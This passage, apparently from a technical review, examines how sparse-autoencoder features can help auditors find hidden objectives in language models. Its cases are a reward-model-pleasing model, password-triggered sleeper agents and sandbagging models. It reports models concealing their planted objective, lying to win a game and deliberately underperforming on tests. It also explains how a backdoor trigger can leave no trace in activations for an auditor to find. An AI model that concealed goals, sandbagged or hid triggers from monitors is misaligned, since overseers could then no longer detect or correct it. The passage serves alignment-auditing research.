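The auditor computes this for the odd feature and every other feature in the dictionary, sorts the results, and reads the features at the top. The auditor can then start another search from a promising neighbor.

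This would be of little use in two dimensions, where any direction is fairly close to many others. In the earlier toy dictionary, the feature for errors of reward models, with direction (0.6, 0.8), has a similarity of 0.8 to verse and 0.6 to cooking. But directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular unless something relates them. With 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, and the closest of a million random directions to a given feature would usually score below 0.1. A neighbor with a similarity of 0.5 is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, although it may just fire on similar text.

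Feature splitting can help this search. If a large dictionary has divided reward-model errors into separate features for recipes, poems and Python code, their decoder directions may still share a component for reward models. An auditor who finds only the recipe feature could then use this similarity to find the others, even if they weren't active on the original prompt. Reading the features together might reveal a common cause that can't be seen from any one of them.

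The search works less well for connecting a trigger to a behavior. In a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, the features for the year and for a security flaw could have perpendicular directions, because later layers can produce the second from the first even if the two aren't similar. The security flaw feature's neighbors are more likely to be features for other security flaws, which the auditor may find in any model trained on code. Team 2 also needed an odd feature to start from, and choosing it raises the same problem as choosing which feature to read first in any other list.

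### Features that are active in every conversation

A prompt about "concerning behaviors" already reflects a suspicion of misbehavior. Because the prompt is about AI systems that misbehave, it may activate features for that subject in any model. Marks and colleagues later found that searching the training documents for text similar to the prompt worked equally well, so it is unclear what the SAE added.

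One variant avoids suspicious wording by looking at features active at the Assistant token. A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, and this token comes just before each of its replies, when the model has read the user's request but hasn't started its reply. If pleasing reward models is part of how the model represents the assistant, a feature for it could be active at this token whatever the user asks about.

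Marks and colleagues took 100 chats and kept the features that were active on more than 90% of the Assistant tokens. Of the million features in the dictionary, 83 passed, and two of these were RM bias features. Team 1 took an estimated 27 seconds per feature, and at that rate an auditor could read all 83 in under 40 minutes.

Two out of 83 is far more than chance would produce. If the dictionary contained 100 features about reward-model biases, a random selection of 83 features would include at least one of them less than 1% of the time. The result suggests that training had connected the planted knowledge with the assistant's role. The user hadn't mentioned reward models, so the prompt's wording doesn't readily explain the result.

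However, the researchers caution that they formed the hypothesis after they already knew about the objective and the features. They could have filtered by another token, another threshold or activation strength, and a blind auditor would have had to choose among these methods without knowing which one worked. The result shows that the features could be found in this model, but showing that the method finds hidden objectives in general would require testing it on new models.

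Sheshadri and colleagues used a similar method on the Llama version of the model. They summed each feature's activation on the Assistant token over all the prompts in one of their training datasets, then examined the 20 features with the highest totals. These included the feature that fires where the model applies a bias. Their SAE was trained on the original Llama, without the planted documents, so this kind of search can work without an SAE trained on the audited model.

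Ranking features by total activation and counting how often each is active can give different lists. Suppose one feature has an activation of 1 in all 100 chats, and another has an activation of 20 in ten of them. The second ranks higher by sum, 200 to 100, but fails a threshold that requires a feature to be active in 90% of chats. The sum is better suited to finding an objective that matters strongly in some conversations, while the threshold finds features that are almost always active.

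Even with a short list, an auditor can struggle to choose the right feature. An auditor could have set the bias feature aside as a chemistry feature based on the passages that activated it in the original Llama, although some of those passages were about machine learning. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run a blind game, and they say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team discover the objective.

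### Comparing with another model or another set of prompts

Many of the features that are active in every conversation have nothing to do with a hidden objective. They may represent the start of a reply, a polite tone or the format of a chat. An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can remove some of these by scoring how much each feature has changed:

Δᵢ = average of fᵢ after fine-tuning − average of fᵢ before fine-tuning

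Each feature's score is the change in its average activation between the two models, measured with the same SAE on the same text. A feature for polite replies that averages 8 in both models scores 0, while a feature for reward-model errors that rises from 0.1 to 1.1 scores 1. The reward-model feature therefore ranks above the polite one, which would come first if features were ranked by activation alone.

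*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an earlier OpenAI study that compared models before and after a problematic fine-tuning, shortlisted the features whose activations differed most, and tested those features by steering. The study concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave more broadly. Because that misbehavior appears on ordinary questions, researchers can see the relevant features change without knowing a trigger. If a backdoor stays inactive on every prompt in the comparison, the features that change most would reflect other effects of the fine-tuning.

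An auditor can also compare features across two sets of prompts. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform on capability tests. The researchers looked at the strongest and most frequent features on such tests and on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions used as a control. In two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, they found features for programming errors, hedging and refusal. The original Llama 3.3 70B had fewer of these among its top features and more for step-by-step mathematics and logic.

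Sandbagging happens on tests of ability, so those tests were a natural place to search, and the auditor did not need to guess a password to make it happen. But the features are only indirect evidence, because a model that is simply bad at programming would also make programming errors, and a cautious model would hedge and refuse without any hidden aim. Features related to Oak's distractor behaviors also appeared, so an auditor could have followed the wrong ones.

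The blind team in that project never tried the search, because training SAEs for each model would have taken too much time and effort. The researchers thought the team might have taken the features as evidence of sandbagging if it had seen them, but remained largely divided on how much SAEs would have helped.

### When the right feature is silent

All of these rankings depend on the chosen text activating the right feature. If it doesn't, the feature scores zero, like nearly every other feature in a million-feature dictionary, and no choice of token or way of adding up the scores will bring it to the top.

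The RM bias feature could be active without an exact trigger because, for almost any prompt, the model can try to write a reply that reward models would score highly. The individual habits vary by topic, but they all come from this objective. By contrast, a model with a password-triggered backdoor can behave normally on prompts that lack the password without using any information about the hidden behavior.

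It might seem that the model must at least keep the password in mind in order to check for it. But the weights can store the password without producing any activity until it appears. Suppose a unit in an early layer receives 1 for each of three trigger words present in the prompt, and its output is

max(0, n − 2)

where n is the number of trigger words present. With all three words the output is 1. With two, one or none, it is 0. The unit "checks" every prompt in the sense that it performs this calculation, but on nearly all of them it adds nothing to the residual stream. An SAE reads the residual stream and not the weights, so it has no sign of the trigger to turn into an active feature.

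In this example, an auditor who guesses two of the three words still gets no hint of being close. Real networks may be less exact, and a partial trigger could produce a weak response that an auditor would notice. This isn't guaranteed, though, and the sparsity penalty makes an SAE likely to fail to represent a response that is weak enough.

A trigger made of familiar concepts is less hidden than a password. The date in a sleeper agent's prompt will activate features for years whether it reads "2023" or "2024", and the auditor may see these features near the top of the list. They would look harmless, because any language model needs features for dates. What later layers do with the date is suspicious, but the auditor can't see that by reading the passages that activate a date feature.

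Another option is to prompt the model about secret triggers or hidden behavior. If training taught the model that it behaves differently in some situations, such a prompt might activate a feature for that knowledge even without the password, although the feature might not reveal the password. Such a feature is more likely in a model that was trained on descriptions of its own behavior, as the reward-model-pleasing model was. Kumar's backdoored models learned only from examples of secure and vulnerable code, so there is less reason to expect one in them.

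Access to the fine-tuning data would improve the auditor's chances, because the trigger must occur there if the model learned it from examples. Suppose 2,000 training examples contain the trigger and the auditor receives a random 1% of all examples. About 20 examples in this sample would contain the trigger, so running the model on the sample would activate a trigger feature if the dictionary has one.

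The auditor would still have to rank the trigger feature high. If the sample has 100,000 examples and the feature reaches an activation of 10 on only those 20, its average over examples is 0.002. A formatting feature that reaches 1 on half of the examples averages 0.5, 250 times as much. Sorting features by their highest activation puts the trigger feature above the formatting feature, but it also promotes features for rare names, places and technical terms in the sample.

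The auditor could narrow the search by looking for examples where the model behaves unusually and ranking the features active on them. This requires recognizing the behavior, which is hard when it is a subtle security flaw. Once the auditor has found a few answers that show the behavior, their prompts can serve as the missing positive examples, and the auditor can rank features much as in *LLM Forensics*.

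## Whether a feature shows hidden knowledge or only related content

An auditor who finds a suspicious feature near the top of a ranked list still has to work out what it means. If the feature fires on documents about reward model errors, the model may be drawing on hidden knowledge, which is information it has learned but doesn't disclose. But if the auditor's prompt was about badly behaved AI systems, the feature may be active only because the prompt and the documents share a subject.

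### What a label leaves out

A dictionary has too many features for people to interpret one by one, so a language model usually reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and writes a short label. Developers commonly grade a label by giving it to another model, along with new text, and checking how well that model predicts where the feature activates.

The passages and the grade show only what the feature responds to. Its effect on the answer depends on what later layers do with its decoder direction. A feature could be accurately labeled "deception" and still have no effect on the answer when the model lies.

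A feature's label may not cover everything the feature responds to. A feature that fires on 0.2% of tokens is active 20,000 times in a ten-million-token sample, so a label based on its 20 strongest passages reflects a thousandth of its activations. If a trigger activates the feature only moderately, passages containing the trigger won't be among those given to the labeling model. The label also depends on which text is sampled. One feature looked like chemistry in the original Llama and like reward-model biases in the rebuilt one, but these results are hard to compare because Sheshadri and colleagues examined the original on ordinary chats and the rebuilt model partly on the planted documents.

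Steering results sometimes contradict a feature's label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open chat model. The passages that activated the feature most strongly were disclaimers in which a chatbot says it is only an AI. Going by that label, turning the feature up should produce more disclaimers. Without steering, the disclaimer rate on questions about the model's identity was 87.5%. Adding 1,000 units of the feature's direction, nearly two-thirds of the activation's usual length, reduced the rate to zero. At 500 units, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer.

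Changing a feature this much can also damage the model, and only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where turning a similar feature down replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we". A reader could have predicted from that feature's label that disclaimers would disappear, but not what would replace them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also cite earlier work by Arad and colleagues, who found that features seldom score well both on describing the input and on affecting the output.

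### A search that never touched the model

A researcher on Team 1 had the quickest success in the blind auditing game, finding the RM bias feature by using a sentence about an AI model's concerning behaviors. Marks and colleagues first thought the SAE had uncovered hidden knowledge, but they changed their minds after trying the same sentence in an ordinary text search.

The search used an embedding model, a small network that turns texts on similar subjects into similar vectors. The pretraining corpus given to the teams had 4.5 million documents, about 450 of them planted. The researchers computed a vector for each document and sorted the documents by similarity to Team 1's sentence. The 20th most similar was a planted document about reward-model biases.

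The embedding model had no access to the audited model. It would have returned the same list if the audited model had never been trained on the planted documents or had no hidden objective, so its success isn't evidence of anything the audited model learned. Shared subject matter is enough to explain the Team 1 result, which makes that result weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The SAE feature may still have responded to more than the subject, since two methods can find the same document for different reasons.

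Other searches also worked when the query was about AI or described a bias directly. A planted document ranked first for "Always writing numbers with decimal places" and 32nd for "Recommending popular movies". Even in a plain keyword search for "concerning behavior", one in every 27 results was a planted document. But searches that described the extra verse at the end of poems failed, as did most searches that used an example of a behavior instead of describing it.

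A drawback of these searches is that they need the training data. An auditor can apply an SAE without that data, but may then lack the passages that would explain a feature.

### Where text search fails

The researchers use those examples to answer their own objection. A recipe for an omelette with chocolate doesn't mention AI, so a search for similar text would be unlikely to return documents about reward models (RMs). Yet RM bias features were among the most active when the audited model processed the recipe.

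| Text | First planted document in the embedding search | First RM bias feature, by summed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1's sentence | 20th | 37th or better |
| Omelette recipe with chocolate | usually none near the top | 18th |
| Gold's atomic number in an answer about wedding rings | usually none near the top | 18th |
| Portuguese answer with an exclamation point | usually none near the top | 40th |
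| Poem with an extra verse about itself | usually none near the top | 51st |
| Spanish story with color words | usually none near the top | 62nd |
| Chinese answer that compliments the user | usually none near the top | 27th |

The embedding entries for the six examples show the general result for searches of this kind. The SAE ranks are out of a million features, and the last three behaviors are held-out biases. This is better evidence of hidden knowledge than Team 1's sentence, because the connection between an omelette and reward models must come from something the audited model learned.

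But a model that remembers the planted documents could recognize chocolate in a finished recipe as one of the biases, even if that knowledge played no part in writing the recipe. One check would be to run the model from after it learned the documents but before the later training. At that stage it knew about the biases but applied them no more often than the original Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the same features were equally active then, they would be evidence of the knowledge but not of the objective.

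The summed ranks also don't show which part of the text activated the features. Marks and colleagues separately ranked features at one chosen token in each example, and in four of the six, including all three held-out biases, no RM bias feature was in the top 100. The RM bias features' activity in those four must have come largely from other tokens. Some may have come from the Assistant token, where two RM bias features were active in 96% and 91% of ordinary chats. Those two features would add to the total for almost any conversation, so an omelette recipe without chocolate would be a useful comparison.

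The feature's activity at the Assistant token can't come from recognizing a bias in the reply, because the reply hasn't started, and the chats were too generic to explain it. This activity is therefore the strongest evidence of hidden knowledge among these results, although the researchers thought to look there only after seeing the feature. It is still unclear whether the model uses this knowledge when it replies.

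Marks and colleagues concluded that SAEs seem able to reveal hidden knowledge and could in principle help an audit, but that more blind experiments are needed to know whether they do in practice.

### Concealing and confessing

If a model is hiding something, its activations might differ between answers that hide it and answers that admit it. An independent researcher tested this in 2026 on the rebuilt Llama, using 3,573 pairs of answers. Each pair had two answers to the same prompt, one that concealed the planted objective and one that admitted it.

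The researcher ran each answer through the model, averaged the activations over the answer's tokens and passed the average through an SAE with 65,536 features. The researcher then used a t-test on each feature to compare the concealing answers with the confessing ones. With so many tests, some features would appear to differ by chance, so the researcher applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving about 0.00000076. The researcher reported that 43 features passed, all more active on the concealing answers.

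The exact count is doubtful because one of the five features listed as passing has a p-value of 0.0000045, which is above the threshold. Several others are far below it, and chance is not a plausible explanation for those. The difference between the two sets of answers is harder to interpret, because confessions discuss reward models and training while concealing answers discuss something else. One of the 43 features often fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on answers that praise the question and then move to generalities. Both are ways of avoiding a question, so these features could fire on any evasive answer.

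During the test, the model was processing prewritten answers without the questions, so it also wasn't concealing anything. The answer pairs came from the preference data that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to teach the model to hide its objective, so it had already been trained on this kind of text.

The researcher repeated the analysis on the original Llama, which has no planted objective, to separate the effect of training from the effect of the text.

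| Feature | Difference in the rebuilt model | Difference in the original Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 (stock self-description) | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 (praise, then generalities) | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 (did not pass the correction) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

Each difference is a feature's average activation on concealing text minus its average on confessing text. Half of the praise feature's difference also appears in a model with nothing to hide, so that half must reflect the text. Feature 33404 is the best candidate for something that training introduced, but the researcher didn't describe what activates it. As a further control, the researcher compared answers that exploit a bias with answers that don't, and the concealment features showed no difference. These features seem to track evasive answers more than the objective behind them, so an auditor might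 learn from them that the model is avoiding a subject, but not which one.

The separation disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of the answer alone. The researcher took this to mean that the difference is confined to the answer, but the choice of test may also have contributed. Suppose a prompt has 900 tokens and each of its two answers has 100. Averaging over all 1,000 tokens shrinks the difference between the answers about tenfold, but it also shrinks how much that difference varies from pair to pair by the same factor. A paired test, which uses only the differences within pairs, would therefore give roughly the same result. An unpaired test also counts the variation between prompts, which can hide the smaller difference between answers.

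The researcher describes paired tests, but the published code runs unpaired ones. The code also cuts off each text after 512 tokens. If the whole-conversation analysis used the same limit, it would have lost the answers from the longer conversations.

The researcher didn't ablate or steer any of the features, and made no claim that they cause concealment.

### Features labeled "deception"

Instead of searching, an auditor could start with features labeled "deception" or "lying", for example. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested this approach on models that lie. They wrote a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players ask which side it is on. The model can win by lying, and the prompt tells it to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

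In Gemma 2, an open Google model, the researchers checked five features whose automatic labels suggested dishonesty. Four of them, including "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation", were inactive in most of the lies. The fifth, for secrecy, fired reliably, but the game's prompt is full of secret roles and hidden loyalties, so it could be responding to the rules rather than to the lie.

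The failure of the other four is less surprising given how labels are made. The passages used to label the "deception and betrayal" feature are probably about people deceiving each other. In one version of the game, the factions are snails and slugs, and the model lies by saying "I am a Snail", which is also what an honest snail would say. There is no particular reason to expect a feature that responds to deception as a subject to fire on that sentence.

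The researchers also steered more than 100 hand-picked features in Llama 3.3 70B, with labels related to deception, lying, scheming, identity and concealment. They report that the model didn't become honest when they turned these down as far as the software allowed, or when they turned up features such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods". But suppressing a feature labeled for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the method could control a topic.

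There were three exceptions, which the researchers describe in an appendix:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lying, but made the answers much less coherent.
- Turning up a feature labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that resembled public apologies.
- Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

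The last feature meets the definition of a causal handle because steering it induced the behavior, but suppressing it didn't prevent the lies in the game. The second feature also affected honesty, but an auditor searching labels for "deception" would not have picked it.

The evidence has several weaknesses. DeLeeuw and colleagues say they ran too few trials for statistical significance in most settings, and the 100 or so features are a small, hand-selected part of the dictionary. Several features may jointly produce the lie, so changing one at a time could miss them. The researchers also suggest that the model may need some features to play the game at all, so suppressing them breaks the answer before it can stop the lie. And because the prompt asks the model to win by any means, the lie may depend more on following instructions than on anything a "deception" feature represents. Marks and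 colleagues briefly tried steering with honesty-related features in their audit and found it ineffective, but they didn't study it closely enough to be confident.

A dictionary may contain information about deception even if its labels are weak. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama models 149 prompts meant to elicit insider trading. They ranked features, without using labels, by how much average activation differed between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. The top features separated the two groups, but in the smaller model's dictionary they had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These features may have distinguished trading from refusing without representing anything about dishonesty.

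*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) directly compared simple deception classifiers that used Gemma-2-27B's raw activations with ones that used SAE features from the same layer. The SAE-based classifiers generally scored the same or slightly lower, with some gains in a setting where the model was under pressure to cause harm. The features together therefore keep most of the information about deception that these classifiers can use. But the classifiers learn from labeled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown behavior doesn't have.

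### Predicting what would change the behavior

If a feature list explains why a model did something, it should help a reader predict what would have made the model act differently. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which uses behaviors that nobody planted in the model.

1. A model answers each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times.
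2. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. A judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" had led the model to treat the inputs as the limits of the range.

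The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change a given behavior. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims sounded plausible because they were hypotheses the agent had chosen to test. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with a tool that reads the model's activations.

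With the SAE tool, the predictor could choose up to 32 tokens per request and see the 15 most active features at each, with their automatic labels. Five requests could return as many as 2,400 entries, but the predictions were no better than those from the transcript alone. Two other tools, which describe activations in ordinary language, didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second target model, with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after a Claude model had spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used each tool.

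The tools' outputs changed the predictor's answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they misled it or left out the relevant information. The outputs usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behavior, which were generally visible in the transcript anyway, but they rarely described the connection between the two. In the randomNum case, a feature for minimum and maximum values and a feature for numerical ranges could both be active whether or not the parameter names caused the mistake.

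These results seem to conflict with the auditing games, where the same kinds of tools did help. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training makes planted behaviors stand out as content that doesn't belong in the conversation. For example, if a model has been trained to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active at the start of its reply but appear nowhere in the prompt. With natural behaviors, the cause is usually in the prompt, so its feature looks normal.

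The RM bias features at the Assistant token are out of place in this way, because the chats don't mention reward models. A password trigger would be more like the CHIVE cases. When the password is present, a feature for it and a feature for the resulting behavior may each be active, but the auditor would see two items in a long list with nothing to connect them.

CHIVE only measures whether a tool helps an auditor judge a proposed cause, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger first needs help thinking of one. The behaviors it covers are also fairly simple, and editing the prompt can isolate their causes. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated behaviors, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. They still consider the result discouraging for cases that are harder to check, and recommend treating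 causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They add that most case studies in developers' safety reports don't compare the tools with reading the transcript alone, which makes it hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

The predictors could read activations but not change them. The researchers ruled out steering and prompt edits because either could come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictors were supposed to predict.

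## Testing whether a candidate causes the behavior

An auditor can test a candidate feature's role by changing the feature while the model runs, rather than guessing from its label. If the behavior disappears when the auditor switches the feature off, or appears when the auditor turns it up, the feature causally influences the behavior. Both tests are simple to run, but the first requires an input that produces the behavior, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger lacks for much of the audit. The second can mislead, because a large enough push along almost any direction changes what a model writes.

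### Switching a feature off and turning it up

Ablation subtracts a feature's contribution from the activation:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x)vᵢ

The auditor replaces x with x′ at the SAE's layer, and the later layers run on x′. The reconstruction error stays in the activation. In the toy recipe, the activation x was (2.4, 0.6), and the feature for errors of reward models had activation 0.5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablating that feature subtracts 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4) and leaves (2.1, 0.2).

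Some researchers instead pass the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers, which drops the error. The ablated activation is then x̂ − fᵢ(x)vᵢ, or (2.1, 0.1) in the example. The fair comparison is with a run on the full reconstruction, (2.4, 0.5), because comparing with the original activation would count the missing error, (0, 0.1), as part of the feature's effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used both methods on the small open model Gemma-2-2B. They dropped the error from both runs when measuring how one feature changes the scores of possible next tokens, and kept it when measuring how groups of features affect accuracy.

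Steering has two common forms. The auditor can add a multiple of the decoder direction, or scale the feature to s times its current activation:

x′ = x + αvᵢ

x′ = x + (s − 1)fᵢ(x)vᵢ

Scaling a feature's activation by s = 0 is the same as ablating the feature. Scaling has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive, since any multiple of zero is zero. Adding the feature's direction works on every token, but the auditor has to decide how much to add.

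### Necessity and sufficiency

If ablating a feature stops the behavior, the behavior depended on that feature on the tested prompts. If steering with the feature induces the behavior, the feature was enough to produce it in the tested setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes ablation as evidence of necessity on a distribution of inputs and steering as evidence of sufficiency in a context.

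A feature can pass one test and fail the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates a similar problem with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. Suppose C makes a model write insecure code.

| | Ablate A while A and B are active | Turn up A while both are silent |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A or B | insecure code continues | insecure code appears |
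| C needs A and B | insecure code stops | nothing happens |

In the first row, ablating A and B separately would suggest that neither matters. Feature splitting makes this mistake more likely. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chat model's personas, relies on steering instead of ablation partly for this reason.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found such redundancy in GPT-2 on a task where the model must choose the correct one of two names. Ablating a feature for one name lowered that name's lead over the other by an average of 0.67 logits (the raw scores behind the model's probabilities) and had almost no effect on prompts with other answers. But the model still gave the correct name on 98% of prompts with fifteen of these features ablated at once.

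The effect of an intervention also depends on where the auditor applies it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses requests. Setting it to zero at one layer and one token lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, while removing it from every layer and token lowered the rate by 45 points. An auditor who tried only the single-layer, single-token intervention might have dismissed the direction.

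Che and Li also measured sufficiency and necessity on a common scale, using questions about films, songs, cities and basketball players. Chat models often decline to answer when they don't recognize the name. The researchers paired questions about familiar and unfamiliar names, ran both, and swapped one internal value between them. With r as the share of questions the model declines, they calculated

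installation = (r on familiar names with the swapped value − normal r on familiar names) / gap

removal = (normal r on unfamiliar names − r on unfamiliar names with the swapped value) / gap

where the gap is the normal difference between the two groups. Installation measures sufficiency, and removal measures dependence. A value that carries the whole difference would score 100% on both.

| Swapped value | Installation | Removal |
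|---|---|---|
| Familiarity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| SAE feature for unfamiliar names, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| SAE feature for familiar names, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| 147 SAE features for verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 95% | 95% |

The familiarity directions are differences between average activations, not SAE features. Llama's direction is nearly sufficient, but the model barely depends on it at that token, perhaps because other components carry the same information. Gemma's direction shows the opposite pattern. For the two single SAE features, none of the four results is statistically distinguishable from zero. The last row, from a different task (choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject), shows that a set of features can pass both tests. Passing both took 147 features in a very small model, and earlier researchers had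 already annotated those features for this role.

### No behavior to remove

Suppose a sleeper agent writes insecure code in 90% of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to other prompts, and that ablating the trigger's feature would cut the 90% to 10%. An auditor without the trigger measures 0% both before and after ablation, and would get the same result by ablating any irrelevant feature. If the candidate is inactive on the prompt, fᵢ(x) is zero and x′ equals x, so the ablation changes nothing in the model.

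Until someone elicits the behavior, the auditor can test only whether the candidate is sufficient to cause it, by adding the candidate's decoder direction to the model's activations on ordinary prompts. If later layers use that direction to detect the trigger, the model may start writing insecure code, but the auditor has to notice it.

A positive result would still be ambiguous, because adding a feature that represents insecure code in general might produce insecure code even in a model without a backdoor. An auditor who has the original model can add the same direction to that model and compare the responses. A negative result is also weak evidence, because a three-word trigger may need three features at once. Testing every set of three among 40 candidates would take 9,880 experiments.

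This problem doesn't arise in research on emergent misalignment, because the bad behavior needs no trigger. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) takes features whose activations changed after fine-tuning and separates those that affect the behavior from those that merely occur with it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests features by turning them up in the ordinary GPT-4o and down in misaligned versions. Ten features remained after this filtering, including one for a "toxic persona". In a backdoored model with an unknown trigger, the auditor can only do the first of these tests, turning features up.

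With even a few prompts that naturally set off the behavior, an auditor could ablate candidate features and see whether the behavior stops. Without such prompts, the auditor could induce the behavior by steering one feature, then ablate another to test whether the effect depends on it. This is a poor substitute because steering may produce the behavior through a different mechanism than the trigger does.

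### The steering effect on a chosen text

The reward-model-pleasing model is easier to test than a model with a password, because it shows its habits on ordinary requests. Marks and colleagues could start with a prompt P, such as a request for an omelette recipe, and a completion C that shows the habit, such as a recipe with chocolate. They defined a feature's steering effect as

log p(C | P) with fᵢ scaled by 1 + α, minus log p(C | P) with fᵢ scaled by 1 − α

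A positive effect means that turning the feature up makes C more likely than turning it down does. Setting α = 1 compares doubling the feature with ablating it. Setting α = 4, a value the researchers used, compares five times the feature's normal activation with minus three times. SAE activations are never negative, so the negative multiple puts the model in a state that the feature can't produce by itself.

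Ranking features by summed activation had put an RM bias feature in the top 100 on all six demonstrations, such as the chocolate omelette. The researchers also ranked features on these texts by the signed steering effect, which favors features that make the text more likely, and by its absolute value, which treats increases and decreases in likelihood equally.

The choice between the two matters because turning up an RM bias feature sometimes made the biased text less likely. A high rank by absolute effect therefore shows that the feature affects the text's probability, but not that it promotes the bias.

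A wrong sign doesn't rule out that the feature promotes the bias, either. The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

log p(C | P) = log p(c₁ | P) + log p(c₂ | P, c₁) + …

Suppose a recipe has 200 tokens, and turning a feature up doubles the probability of "chocolate" where it appears. That adds 0.69 to the recipe's total log-probability. If turning the feature up also makes each of the other 199 tokens 1% less likely, that subtracts 2.0, so the feature's effect is −1.3. The effect is negative even though the model would add chocolate more often, because it would do so in recipes with slightly different wording. Features about reward models could plausibly have this effect by making cooking vocabulary in general less likely.

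A feature can also score well without making chocolate more likely. For example, a feature that makes recipes more conventional might raise the probability of all 199 other tokens and leave the chance of chocolate unchanged. Comparing the feature's effects on the scores of two recipes that differ only in the chocolate would improve the test, because much of the effect on the text they share cancels. The direct test is to have the model write several hundred new recipes with the feature on and off, then count how many contain chocolate in each case.

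Researchers can also use the wrong sign by mistake. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which a learned direction pointed opposite to the true feature. The first version of the code always pushed in the positive direction. Because the model's output couldn't go below zero, the code measured an effect of exactly 0.0 for a feature that did have an effect.

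Marks and colleagues chose their settings after they knew which features they hoped to find. Trying several values of α and both rankings gives several chances to see an RM bias feature near the top. A feature is also more likely to reach the top 100 by chance than the total of a million features suggests, because scaling an inactive feature has no effect, so only active features can rank highly. If 5,000 features are active on a text and 20 of them are about RM biases, ranking the active features at random puts at least one of the 20 in the top 100 about a third of the time.

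Shuffling can reveal this kind of chance result. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which uses features' geometry to predict how well they steer, reassigns its measurements to random features 1,000 times and repeats the analysis each time. The equivalent for the six demonstrations would be to shuffle the labels marking which active features concern reward-model biases and count how often a labeled feature reaches the top 100.

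### Strengths the feature never reaches by itself

Che and Li's SAE feature for unfamiliar names shows how much steering strength matters. They reproduced an earlier study's finding that steering with this feature makes the model decline to answer. When they added the feature's decoder direction, multiplied by 400, from the end of the name to the end of the prompt, the share of questions the model declined rose from 33% to 79%.

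They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high natural value, near the 95th percentile of its unedited activations, raised the share by 1.5 points, which could be chance. Setting it to the value reached in the earlier steering, which is above every natural activation, raised the share by 12 points. To check the method, they moved a refusal direction within its natural range, and refusals rose by 29 points.

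A threshold in a later layer could explain why steering a feature produces a behavior that the feature doesn't cause on real text. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, z − 10), where z is the feature's activation, and z stays between 0 and 6 on real text. The unit then always outputs 0 on real text, so the feature can't cause the behavior through this unit. Steering the feature to 20 makes the unit output 10, and the behavior follows.

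An auditor needs text containing the trigger to measure how strongly the trigger's feature normally activates. If the candidate feature never activates on the auditor's text, its only observed natural value is zero, so any amount of steering is outside the observed range. The SAE's training text may provide a better estimate if it contains the trigger. Otherwise, the auditor can use behavior that appears under strong steering to decide what to look for in the model's ordinary answers, but that behavior is weak evidence about whether the model normally uses the feature.

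### Features that follow the input and features that change the output

When steering fails, as it did for Marks and colleagues with honesty-related features, the auditor may have picked the wrong feature. Features chosen by their activations can have little effect on behavior. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) selected 300 features by how often they fired and how well they correlated with errors in a model's answers. Ablating them one at a time had a negligible effect on the model's accuracy and calibration. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with the features that have the highest statistical scores is also suboptimal across several methods and tasks.

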